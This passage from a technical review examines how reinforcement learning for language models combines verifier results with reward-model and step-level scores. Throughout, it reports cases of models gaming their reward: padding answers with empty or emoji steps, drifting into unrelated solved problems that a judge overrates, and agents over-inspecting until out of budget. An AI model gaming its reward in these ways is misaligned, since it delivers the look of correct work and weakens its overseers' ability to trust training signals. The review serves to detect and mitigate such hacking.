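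The judge also seems to be less accurate on wrong answers. It agreed with human graders on 91.2% of all 500 test answers and 94.6% of the correct ones, which implies about 85% agreement on the 168 wrong ones. The test only included answers from the untrained model, so agreement could be lower once training starts to exploit the judge's errors.

When Tan and colleagues trained with the judge's score as the only reward, the model learned to do this. On one difficult number-theory problem, all three sampled answers began with real work, then switched to the same unrelated vector problem and solved it neatly. This run had no correctness reward, but one would not have helped in a group where every answer was wrong.

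Training length may matter too. Tao and colleagues' published curves for HERO end at about step 300. In Tan and colleagues' judge-only run, accuracy rose until about that point and collapsed only after step 600. Grading wrong answers could therefore help early in training and still do serious harm later.

The time before a collapse varies greatly, though. When Tao and colleagues used the reward model alone on hard-to-verify problems, accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% by step 100, and later to nearly zero. On easy-to-verify problems, accuracy reached about 80% and remained stable. They tested the grading of wrong answers on the easy-to-verify problems, where the reward model was harder to exploit even without a verifier.

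The results Tao and colleagues report on hard-to-verify problems can't show whether HERO would remain stable when trained on them. In the main results, the model trained with the reward model alone scores 79.6% on MATH500. The run that collapsed can't have produced this score at its end, so the score must come from an earlier checkpoint or another run. If Tao and colleagues chose HERO's checkpoints in a similar way, a later collapse wouldn't appear in the results.

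The two teams may also have had different proportions of all-wrong groups. Tan and colleagues removed problems that a reference model never solved, which left less to gain from grading wrong answers. Neither paper reports how many uniform groups were all wrong and how many all correct.

A useful experiment would keep the data and the reward model fixed, turn the reward-model scores on and off separately for all-correct and all-wrong groups, and train for at least 1,000 steps. Without that evidence, a developer could start by using the scores only in all-correct groups. If many groups are all wrong, and people agree with how the reward model ranks the answers in them, the developer could then use the scores there too, with a low weight applied after normalisation.

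## Adding scores for individual reasoning steps

The designs so far give each answer a single reward-model score, which all its tokens share. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, so the update can reinforce a sound step and discourage a flawed one in the same answer. But the language model controls how many steps it writes, and that number affects how much reward an answer can receive.

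### Why a sum of step scores pays for length

Suppose an answer has K steps with scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, each between 0 and 1. The verifier returns v, and a correct answer is worth c. Leaving aside any KL penalty, the return for tokens in step k is

$$R_k = c\,v + \sum_{i=k}^{K} s_i.$$

An answer can earn the correctness reward only once, but it earns a step score for every step. Because the scores are never negative, even a useless step with a score of 0.1 raises the return of every step before it.

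In 2024, Gao and colleagues saw a model exploit this. They used the same PPO setup as in their test of outcome reward models, with c = 5, but added scores from a process reward model instead. After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH had fallen to 11.16%, less than half its level before training.

One sampled answer shows what the model had learned. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 even though they did nothing to solve the problem. It then added steps of a single word or emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42. Correctness can contribute at most 5 and each step at most 1, so the answer must have had at least 142 steps.

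The way Gao and colleagues labelled steps may have contributed. They had a larger model complete the solution eight times from each step, and marked the step correct if any completion reached the right answer. A step that repeats earlier work rarely prevents the model from reaching the right answer, so this method would usually mark it correct.

Simple corrections for length didn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues tried dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for each step, but some artificially padded solutions still had higher returns than the originals. Standardising the scores only delayed the collapse, with accuracy at 29.66% after two passes and 12.36% after five.

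### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit the return. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$s_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(s_k - \eta,\, 0).$$

Each clipped score lies between −η and 0, so the return of a whole answer satisfies

$$c\,v - \eta K \le R_1 \le c\,v.$$

Extra steps can no longer raise the return, and steps that score below the threshold lower it.

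Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one and drops the score of the last step:

$$s_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1,\\ s_k & \text{if } k = K-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

When we add these differences from step k onwards, all the later scores cancel:

$$R_k = c\,v + (s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + s_{K-1} = c\,v + s_k.$$

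The last step's return is just cv. Since no score exceeds 1, the return can't exceed c + 1, however many steps the answer has.

For example, a correct answer might have five steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. We can pad it just before the last step with either ten empty steps that score 0.2 each or ten repetitions of a sound step that score 0.9 each. The table gives the return of the whole answer with c = 5 and η = 0.75.

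| Answer | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no padding | 9.10 | 4.95 | 5.90 | 5.00 |
| Correct, ten empty steps added | 11.10 | −0.55 | 5.90 | 5.00 |
| Correct, ten repeated steps added | 18.10 | 4.95 | 5.90 | 5.00 |
| Wrong, same scores, ten repeated steps added | 13.10 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under the plain sum, a padded wrong answer scores higher than an unpadded correct one. Under Clip, the penalty for empty steps is so large that the correct answer containing them scores lower than the padded wrong one. Repeated steps don't affect the total under Clip, because they score above the threshold.

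With Delta, padding does not change the total, but the returns of single steps still give the model a small incentive to pad. After the fourth step, the model can write its final step, whose tokens get a return of 5.0, or an empty step, whose tokens get 5.2. The update therefore slightly favours the empty step. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because the empty step's return drops to 4.45 and no intermediate step can have a higher return than finishing.

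The table shows accuracy on MATH for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, both when it always chose the most likely token and when it sampled its answers at random.

| Reward | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correctness and raw step scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correctness and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
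| Correctness and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both techniques prevented the collapse, but their benefit over correctness rewards alone is small. With 5,000 test problems, the combined version's 0.86-point lead in the first column is within sampling error. Gao and colleagues also tried that version on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, accuracy on MATH changed by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the model chose the most likely token. With random sampling, it rose for every model, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which suggests a real but modest gain.

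### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A bounded return can still favour the wrong answers. A stronger requirement is that extra rewards never change which policy is best, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do next (here, the language model itself). In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards meet this requirement. They were responding to failures such as a simulated bicycle rider that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away.

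Their solution, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state. Moving from state x to state x′ earns the extra reward

$$F(x, x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x),$$

where γ is the discount that the task applies to later rewards. Language-model training usually has γ = 1. For an answer whose states run from the bare prompt $x_0$ to the finished text $x_K$, the extra rewards then add up to

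$$[\Phi(x_1) - \Phi(x_0)] + \dots + [\Phi(x_K) - \Phi(x_{K-1})] = \Phi(x_K) - \Phi(x_0).$$

If every finished answer has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(x₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every answer to that prompt therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change and padding an answer earns no extra reward.

The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, so the score of a frozen process reward model qualifies.
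- The extra reward uses the same discount as the task.
- The potential is zero wherever an answer ends, including answers that the length limit cuts off.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward that doesn't have this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

Delta doesn't meet the conditions for potential-based shaping, even though its terms cancel. Its total, cv + s₁, includes the score of the first step, and the model chooses that step. Suppose one first step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, while another scores 0.3 and leads to a correct answer 70% of the time. With c = 5, the expected totals are 3.9 and 3.8, so Delta favours the step that succeeds less often. Clip doesn't meet the conditions either, because its total depends on how many low-scoring steps the answer contains.

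A developer could meet the conditions by rewarding each step with its score minus the previous step's score, and by setting the final potential to zero. The return from step k onwards would then be

$$R_k = c\,v - s_{k-1}.$$

The model has already written step k−1 by this point, so $s_{k-1}$ works like the mean that GRPO subtracts. Subtracting it can reduce noise if it predicts success well, but doesn't change the average update. PPO's value model already serves the same purpose.

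Safe step rewards can therefore help a model learn faster, but they can't teach it to prefer sound reasoning over a lucky guess that reaches the same answer. A step reward that teaches this preference has to change which policy is best, which makes it exploitable. The following designs from 2026 all accept this risk and try to limit it by tying the step scores to the outcome.

### PRPO adds the outcome to every step

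Process Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO), which Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, describe, gives each token the score of its own step without adding the scores of later steps. If $s_{i,k}$ is the score of step k in answer i, the advantage is

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{s_{i,k} - 0.5}{0.289} + \big(v_i - \text{mean}(v)\big).$$

The constants standardise the step scores. They are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the range of the process reward model's output. Normalisation of the correctness part subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

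The formula gives step scores a great deal of influence. Within a group, a step's advantage is exactly 1 higher if the answer is correct, and raising the step's score by 0.289 has the same effect. If half the answers are correct, a step that scores 0.9 in a wrong answer gets an advantage of 0.88, and a step that scores 0.3 in a correct answer gets −0.19. The formula also uses a fixed mean of 0.5 for the scores, so if most steps score well above that, the update will reinforce most of them whether or not the answer is correct.

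Ding and colleagues added the outcome because training on step advantages alone had failed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote shorter and shorter answers until it produced meaningless short strings. Gao and colleagues saw the opposite, probably because Ding and colleagues centred the scores. Raw scores are never negative, so each extra step adds reward. After centring, a step with a below-average score lowers the answer's total, so a shorter answer can score higher.

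They hypothesize that negative advantages on many early tokens can outweigh a later positive one, making the whole beginning of the answer less likely, but they give no figures for the failed run. Adding the outcome reward also can't help when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, because only the step advantages remain.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500 after training with eight answers per prompt. PRM-Avg adds an answer's average step score to its correctness reward, and PURE bases its credit on the lowest step score.

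| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on correctness | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| PRM-Avg | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PURE | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |

With the smaller model, PRPO solved 16 more problems out of 500 than GRPO, but only two more than PRM-Avg, which gives each answer a single reward. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the information in the scores, and little from assigning them to particular steps.

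PRPO also depends heavily on where the steps begin and end. It splits each answer at five points where the model was especially uncertain about the next token. Splitting answers into equal parts instead reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 29.8%, and splitting them at random reduced it to 2.4%. The same model scored 49.8% before training when its prompt included four worked examples, so poor boundaries lowered accuracy by much more than the step scores raised it.

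### VeriGate uses step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) avoids mixing the verifier's results with step scores. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO on the verifier's results. If every answer is correct, the group produces no update. *VeriGate* uses step scores only when every answer is wrong, the case in which PAPO and most gates ignore quality.

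The gate opened often because the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct answers for 45.6% of the prompts in MATH before training, and still produced none for 39.9% after one pass of GRPO.

For each step, the method adds up the scores from that step to the end of the answer, and then standardises these sums over all the steps in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{K_i} s_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}.$$

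The verifier and the process reward model never contribute to the same group, so their scores don't need a common scale. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the step advantages about as large as ordinary GRPO advantages. No weight reduces them, so the process reward model has full influence over all-wrong groups.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. They argue that this makes the scores harder to exploit. But the proof doesn't cover an answer that has more steps. Suppose one wrong answer has three steps that score 0.9 each and another has six that score 0.5 each. The first step of the longer answer gets an advantage of 1.51, compared with 1.14 for the shorter one, even though its steps score lower. The last step gets −1.55 in the longer answer and −1.06 in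 the shorter one, mainly because no later scores are added to theirs. The formula therefore still rewards length early in an answer and discourages finishing it.

The table averages the published accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Verifier only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of an answer's step scores, no verifier | 10.0% |
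| The same product, used only in all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages, no verifier | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Without the gate, both ways of using the step scores did worse than GRPO with only the correctness reward. When the gate was used, giving each answer a single combined score did nearly as well as giving each step its own advantage.

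Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative gains. The average scores rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one competition benchmark, AMC.

They also examined hard prompts that the model still never solved after one pass of GRPO. On these prompts, a second process reward model, not used in training, gave VeriGate's answers an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for answers from a model trained on the product of step scores. The reward model used in training had rated that other model's answers much higher, so VeriGate seems to exploit its scorer less. But only 1.6% of VeriGate's answers to these prompts were correct, against 1.7% for the other model, so its higher scores from the second reward model hadn't yet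 led to more solutions.

### Separate standardisation for agents

Step scores should matter more for agents, which may take dozens of actions before anyone can check the result. An agent's step is usually a turn, in which the model writes a response, takes an action and receives the outcome.

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate desktop software. A 27-billion-parameter model divided each attempt into subgoals. It then scored every action and every subgoal between 0 and 1, and multiplied the two to get the action's process score s. The advantage for step t of attempt i is

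$$A_{i,t} = \frac{v_i - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{std}(v)} + 0.5\,\frac{s_{i,t} - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)},$$

where the second mean and standard deviation cover every step of all eight attempts at the task. This is decoupled normalisation applied to steps, so the weight of 0.5 sets the relative influence of the two signals. The formula doesn't add up later scores, and the judge's scale gives redundant actions at most 0.2, so padding should usually get a negative advantage.

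Averaged over three runs, the trained model completed 34.5% of its tasks in three applications from OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop tasks. Training with GRPO on outcomes alone gave 30.4%, or about six fewer tasks out of roughly 140. Adding step scores from another judge, SeekJudge, in the same way gave 31.4%, so the quality of the scores seems to matter at least as much as the formula for adding them.

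A cap on the total is another way to stop extra steps from paying. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), Xu, Pei and colleagues replace the judge with fixed rules that check particular claims, for example whether a quotation appears in its source. They weight the checks so that the process reward P can't exceed 1 for a whole attempt, and give the attempt a total reward of

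$$R = w\,v + (1-w)\,P.$$

With the cap, both signals range from 0 to 1. Training uses w = 1 for the first 50 updates and then draws w at random between 0 and 1 for each group. When w is below 0.5, a wrong answer that passes every check can score higher than a correct one that passes none.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 60.18% with these rewards and 57.73% with outcome rewards alone. Xu and colleagues also trained it only on process rewards, which checked steps accurately using the benchmark's own list of supporting facts. It then reached 47.27%, barely above the untrained model's 46.78%.

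### When step scores crowd out finishing the task

Neither centring nor standardising guarantees that an agent will finish its work. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. In three types of task, the agent selected, ordered or trimmed shots. In the fourth, Fine Cut, it added sound and transitions and produced a finished video. The outcome reward was a graded score between 0 and 1, assigned by rules, a language-model judge or both.

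A different language model rated every turn −1, 0 or +1, and Zhao and colleagues averaged three such ratings to get the process score $s_{i,t}$. They added it to the standardised outcome advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{s_{i,t} - \text{mean}_t(s)}{\text{std}_t(s)}.$$

This method calculates a separate mean and standard deviation for each turn number across all eight attempts at a task. It compares an attempt's tenth turn only with the tenth turns of the other attempts, even if they have reached different stages of the work.

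One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30, using

$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3 \qquad \text{for } 20 < u < 30.$$

The cube makes the weight fall quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. The table shows results on 81 tasks from films that weren't in the training data, with four attempts at each task. Truncated attempts ran out of turns or text before the agent finished.

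| Training | Average score on the three shorter task types | Fine Cut score | Turns per attempt | Truncated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.15 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.56 | 0.20 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.41 | 0.24 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.57 | 0.29 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent made three times as many tool calls as with outcome rewards alone, and often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of budget. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. A likely cause is that the judge rated inspection and checking highly, so the agent learned to do more of both than the task needed. The arithmetic that produced Gao and colleagues' empty steps can't be the cause, because this formula doesn't add up positive scores.

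Reducing the weight to zero returned scores on the three shorter task types to about the level of outcome-only training. It also raised the Fine Cut score to 0.29, compared with 0.24 for the fixed weight and 0.20 for outcomes alone. Fine Cut may gain the most from step scores because its attempts mix good and bad turns. Before training, the judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 55% and 9% for selecting shots. An outcome advantage is the same for every turn in an attempt, so it is least informative when the turns vary in quality.

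The results come from one training run per method, and only 26 of the test tasks were Fine Cut. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so the same schedule may not suit another task. Xu and colleagues also report gains from the opposite order, starting with outcome rewards alone and adding process rewards later. Their rule-based checks may be harder to exploit than a judge's ratings, which would make late process rewards safer. Neither team compared the two orders on the same task.

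## Setting how much the score may count, and catching reward hacking

Every design for combining the two signals has a setting that controls the reward model's influence, such as the weight λ in a sum or the ranges α and β in stratified normalisation. With a higher setting, the language model learns more from real differences in quality, but also more from the reward model's mistakes, including any it has begun to exploit.

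### How much influence to allow

Tao and colleagues got the best results for HERO with a range of 0.05 on easy-to-verify problems and 0.1 or 0.2 on a mixture. Accuracy dropped slightly when the range grew further. They report no repeated runs, so the direction of the result is more useful than the exact values.

The range cancels in uniform groups, so the table shows its effect in groups with both correct and wrong answers. The middle column uses the running example. The last column uses a group of eight with one correct answer, one wrong answer that the reward model scores far above the rest, and six other wrong answers with nearly equal scores.

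| α = β | Share of reward variance that comes from the reward model | Advantage of the high-scoring wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.67 |

At 0.05, the update discourages the high-scoring wrong answer. At 0.2, it reinforces that answer about a quarter as strongly as the correct one. This reinforcement is useful if the verifier rejected a correct answer because of its format, which happens more often on hard-to-verify problems. That could explain why wider ranges helped on the mixture.

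A strong quality signal also helped in PAPO, where halving the weight on the judge's score lowered OlympiadBench results by about 3 points. The share of rollouts with zero advantage hardly changed, so the drop came from weaker comparisons rather than fewer ones. But PAPO uses the score only to compare correct answers, and its judge agreed closely with people on those. Neither result supports giving a large weight to a reward model that hasn't been tested within each class.

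### How finely to grade

A finer scale separates more answers, but some of the differences are noise. Suppose each score equals the answer's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation τ. If one answer is better than another by d, the chance that it gets the higher score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The chance is 76% when the gap in quality equals τ, but only 53% when the gap is a tenth of τ. A continuous score ranks the two answers anyway, whereas a coarse scale would usually give both the same score.

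Coarse scales make fewer false distinctions, but each false distinction can have a large effect. In Tan and colleagues' comparison with human graders, the judge marked down about 4 of the roughly 238 correct answers that people gave the top score. If such errors are independent, the judge would wrongly mark down at least one answer in about 13% of groups of eight flawless answers, while a continuous reward model would create a false ranking in practically every such group. When the judge marks down exactly one of the eight, PAPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38.

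PAPO's only direct test of a finer scale was the five-level rubric mentioned earlier. OlympiadBench accuracy rose from 51.3% to 54.7%, but the test also used a larger judge. The new levels separate a correct solution that skips routine algebra (0.75) from one whose argument doesn't support its conclusion (0.25). A larger judge may be better at making that distinction, so the gain could come from the judge, the rubric or both.

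The control runs with random scores suggest that extra levels help little by themselves. Accuracy peaked at 42.9% with five random levels, hardly better than with three. More levels should help only if the judge can tell them apart.

A developer can test this by scoring the same answers twice with a small, irrelevant change. Tan and colleagues gave the judge the reference solution and the model's answer in the opposite order, and 326 of 332 scores stayed the same. For a reward model, the change could be a harmless rewording of the answer. Pan and colleagues note that minor rewording can alter scores substantially, because the new wording may not have appeared in the reward model's training data. If rewording typically moves a score by 0.5, the developer can reasonably treat answers whose scores differ by less than that as tied.

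### Two kinds of run that collapsed

Tao and colleagues trained on four sets of problems with the reward model alone, and their results show what reward hacking looks like when nothing restrains it.

| Training problems | Average reward-model score | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to verify | Rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, then above 40 by step 150 | About 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100, nearly zero at step 150 |
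| Mixed | Rose steadily past 35 | About 80% at step 100, nearly zero at step 150 |
| Easy to verify | Rose more slowly | About 80% by step 120, then stable |
| DAPO's problems, also easy to verify | Rose moderately | Stable at about 75% to 78% |

The score rose in all four runs, so a rising score isn't proof of reward hacking. It rose fastest in the two runs that failed. On the mixed problems, accuracy fell from near its best to almost zero in 50 steps.

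Tan and colleagues' judge-only run failed more slowly. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. The answers then grew much longer, eventually reaching about 6,500 tokens, while accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, and the judge's average score approached its maximum of 1.

Tan and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. Each time training reinforces a long, wrong answer that the judge overrated, the model writes more answers like it, which gives the judge more chances to overrate them.

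The failure was much less visible on easy problems. Tan and colleagues sampled three answers per problem from the collapsed model. On an easier number-theory problem, all three were correct, but they averaged 1,522 tokens, compared with 519 for a model trained on correctness alone. On the competition problem where the collapsed model drifted into an unrelated vector exercise, all three were wrong, while the comparison model got all three right. A held-out test of easy problems could therefore have missed the collapse.

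Neither team included the verifier's reward in these runs. Both also report setting the KL penalty to zero for these models, so nothing explicitly kept the language model close to its starting point.

### What adding the verifier prevents

A verifier can break the feedback loop in groups that contain a correct answer. Suppose a group of eight has two correct answers and one wrong answer full of polished filler, and the judge scores those three 1 and the rest 0. If the judge's score is the only reward, each of the three gets an advantage of 1.29. PAPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong answer with filler −0.58.

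All-wrong groups lack this protection, and they should be especially common on hard-to-verify problems. Adding the verifier's reward might therefore do little to prevent the fastest collapse in Tao and colleagues' experiments unless the developer first improves the verifier or drops those groups.

A verifier also can't prevent a correct answer from getting a higher score through style, repetition or padding, including the empty steps that process reward models sometimes reward. The length experiment described earlier shows that this can eventually reduce accuracy, even when scores are compared only among correct answers.

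Longer answers aren't always worse. PAPO's answers grew to about 4,600 tokens while accuracy rose to 52%, whereas multiplying the two rewards gave answers of up to about 1,700 tokens and hardly improved on correctness alone. On problems that both models solved, 47.7% of PAPO's answers included an explicit check of the result, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on correctness alone.

Before training, the judge favored answers that claimed to check themselves barely more than people did. Answers with such phrases averaged 0.88 from the judge and 0.86 from people, while answers without them averaged 0.84 and 0.83. But a language model can learn to exploit a small preference during training, so the comparison is worth repeating on later rollouts.

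### What to log during training

The combined reward hides which signal is rising, so developers should log the signals separately. The table lists five measurements and suitable responses.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average verifier result and average reward-model score | The score rises while the share of correct answers stays flat or falls | The model is exploiting the scorer | Lower the score's weight and read the highest-scoring answers |
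| Spread of scores within each group | It grows, or shrinks almost to zero | The score's influence has changed, or the answers have become alike | Rescale the scores, or stop normalisation from stretching tiny gaps |
| Share of correct–wrong pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher | It rises towards 50% | The reward model no longer recognises correct answers | Refresh the reward model or remove it |
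| Length of correct and wrong answers, separately | Length grows without any gain in accuracy | Padding | Check whether scores favour length, and stop grading wrong answers |
| Accuracy on held-out problems, judged by another method | It falls while the training rewards rise | The model is exploiting the scorer, the verifier or both | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint |

Average scores can be compared over time only if the prompts stay the same, because the score's offset differs between prompts. A developer can set aside a few hundred prompts and score new answers to them at regular intervals.

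The share of pairs in which a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one is 1 minus the AUROC. It is 50% in the running example and averaged about 21% in Tao and colleagues' sample of mixed groups. This share is worth calculating for the final advantages as well as the raw scores. If the design is meant to preserve correctness order, the share for the advantages should be zero, and a nonzero share suggests a bug or an unsuitable weight.

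Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a reward model lost its ability to rank answers as training moved a summarisation model away from its starting point. They measured the reward model's accuracy against a more capable judge, which stood in for true quality. Accuracy fell towards 50%, while the scores the reward model gave kept rising.

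Neither the AUROC nor the share of misranked pairs covers uniform groups, so people should regularly read a sample of the highest-scoring answers from those groups. Repeated phrases across answers to unrelated prompts are a particularly clear sign of reward hacking.

The held-out test should use a different judge from the one in training, because the same judge would make the same mistakes that the model has learned to exploit. If training uses a rule-based verifier, the test could use people or a language model that compares each answer with a reference. The test should include problems hard enough that the model often fails.

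Frequent tests matter because a developer who tested Tao and colleagues' mixed run only every 100 steps would have seen good accuracy at step 100 and a ruined model at step 200. Tan and colleagues tested every 10 steps in most of their runs. If each test has 500 problems and accuracy is 80%, the standard error of the difference between two independent tests is about 2.5 points. A fall of 5 points, twice that, is a good reason to pause and test again.

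After a confirmed fall, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and turn off the scores in all-wrong groups, where they can do the most harm. If the problem comes back, the developer can then lower the scores' weight in the other groups too.

### Limiting drift and training time

Both kinds of collapse above occurred without a KL penalty, so adding one is an obvious precaution, but it has to be large enough. Ono and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent collapse in a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model, even when combined with their own method.

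Another option is to use the reward model only briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because they found that longer training with them might lead to reward hacking.

Rules scored the mathematics, programming and logic problems, while reward models scored general prompts, so this did not test mixing both signals on one answer. The developers had avoided neural reward models in an earlier model, R1-Zero, also out of concern about reward hacking, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the decisions behind the project.

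How long a reward model stays useful depends on the data, the learning rate and the scorer, so the limit of 400 steps may not suit other training runs. Tao and colleagues' model lost most of its accuracy within 100 steps on hard-to-verify problems, while Tan and colleagues' model kept improving for about 300 steps.

Introducing the reward model late also has a drawback. By then, the language model's answers have moved away from those the reward model was trained on, so its scores may be unreliable from the first step that uses them. Zhao and colleagues had success with the reverse order, reducing the weight on process scores to zero during training. With either order, it is worth testing the reward model on fresh rollouts before switching it on.

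### Refreshing the reward model

Refreshing the reward model means retraining it on the language model's recent answers, including those that exploit the old reward model's mistakes. The verifier can easily label many of these answers as correct or wrong, but its labels don't teach the reward model how to rank two correct answers or two wrong ones. That requires new comparisons of such pairs, usually from people or a stronger judge.

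The cost of repeated training can deter developers from using reward models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists the need for a retraining pipeline among DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning process reward models. Self-labelled data is cheaper but may not help for long, as Chen and Pan found with their image judge.

In their review of earlier work, Ono and colleagues describe an alternative that requires fewer resources. It keeps the old comparisons but gives more weight to those between answers that the current language model is likely to write. Reweighting can't supply information about types of answer that never appeared in the old data.

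After each refresh, the developer also has to rescale the scores, because the new reward model's scores may have a different zero point and spread. The change should take effect between batches, as with refitting a scale.

### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores can cancel some of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse when this works. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

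$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can never bring it below 50%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

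Some developers lower the reward when the models' scores differ, which catches errors that only some of the models make. But if every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the error doesn't make their scores differ, and it stays in the average. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone aren't enough to detect such a shared error, because the same scores would arise if the long answers really were better.

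A verifier provides the outside evidence needed to detect shared errors about correctness but not about style, so people still need to check some of the rankings of correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab tested averaging reward-model scores on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the reward models chose one. On 120 test problems, averaging the scores of five models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging also clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. No other way they tested of combining the five scores chose clearly better answers than a plain average.

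Even so, choosing answers by their average score gave a correct answer for only 10.0% of the problems and missed an available correct answer for another 26.7%. The test was difficult because the small model rarely solved these problems, and it involved choosing among existing answers rather than training. It still suggests that averaging reduces score inflation but does not necessarily make the scores good at identifying correct answers.

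### Discounting advantages whose sign is uncertain

Ono and colleagues instead use one reward model and reduce the influence of scores that seem fragile. Their method, SignCert-PO, measures fragility by how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage.

A typical reward model first turns an answer into a list of numbers h, called its features, and then computes the score as w·h + b, where w is a list of learned weights. With mean-only normalisation, b cancels and the advantage of answer j is

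$$A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. The smallest change in w that could reverse the advantage's sign has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

Answer j gets a small Δ_j if its score is close to the group mean or its features are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is a threshold recalculated for each batch. If Δ_j is below ε, the multiplier is negative and reverses the answer's update.

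The running example shows the calculation with made-up feature distances and ε = 0.45. The advantages use the reward model alone.

| Answer | Original advantage | Distance from average features | Δ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| B (correct) | −2 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
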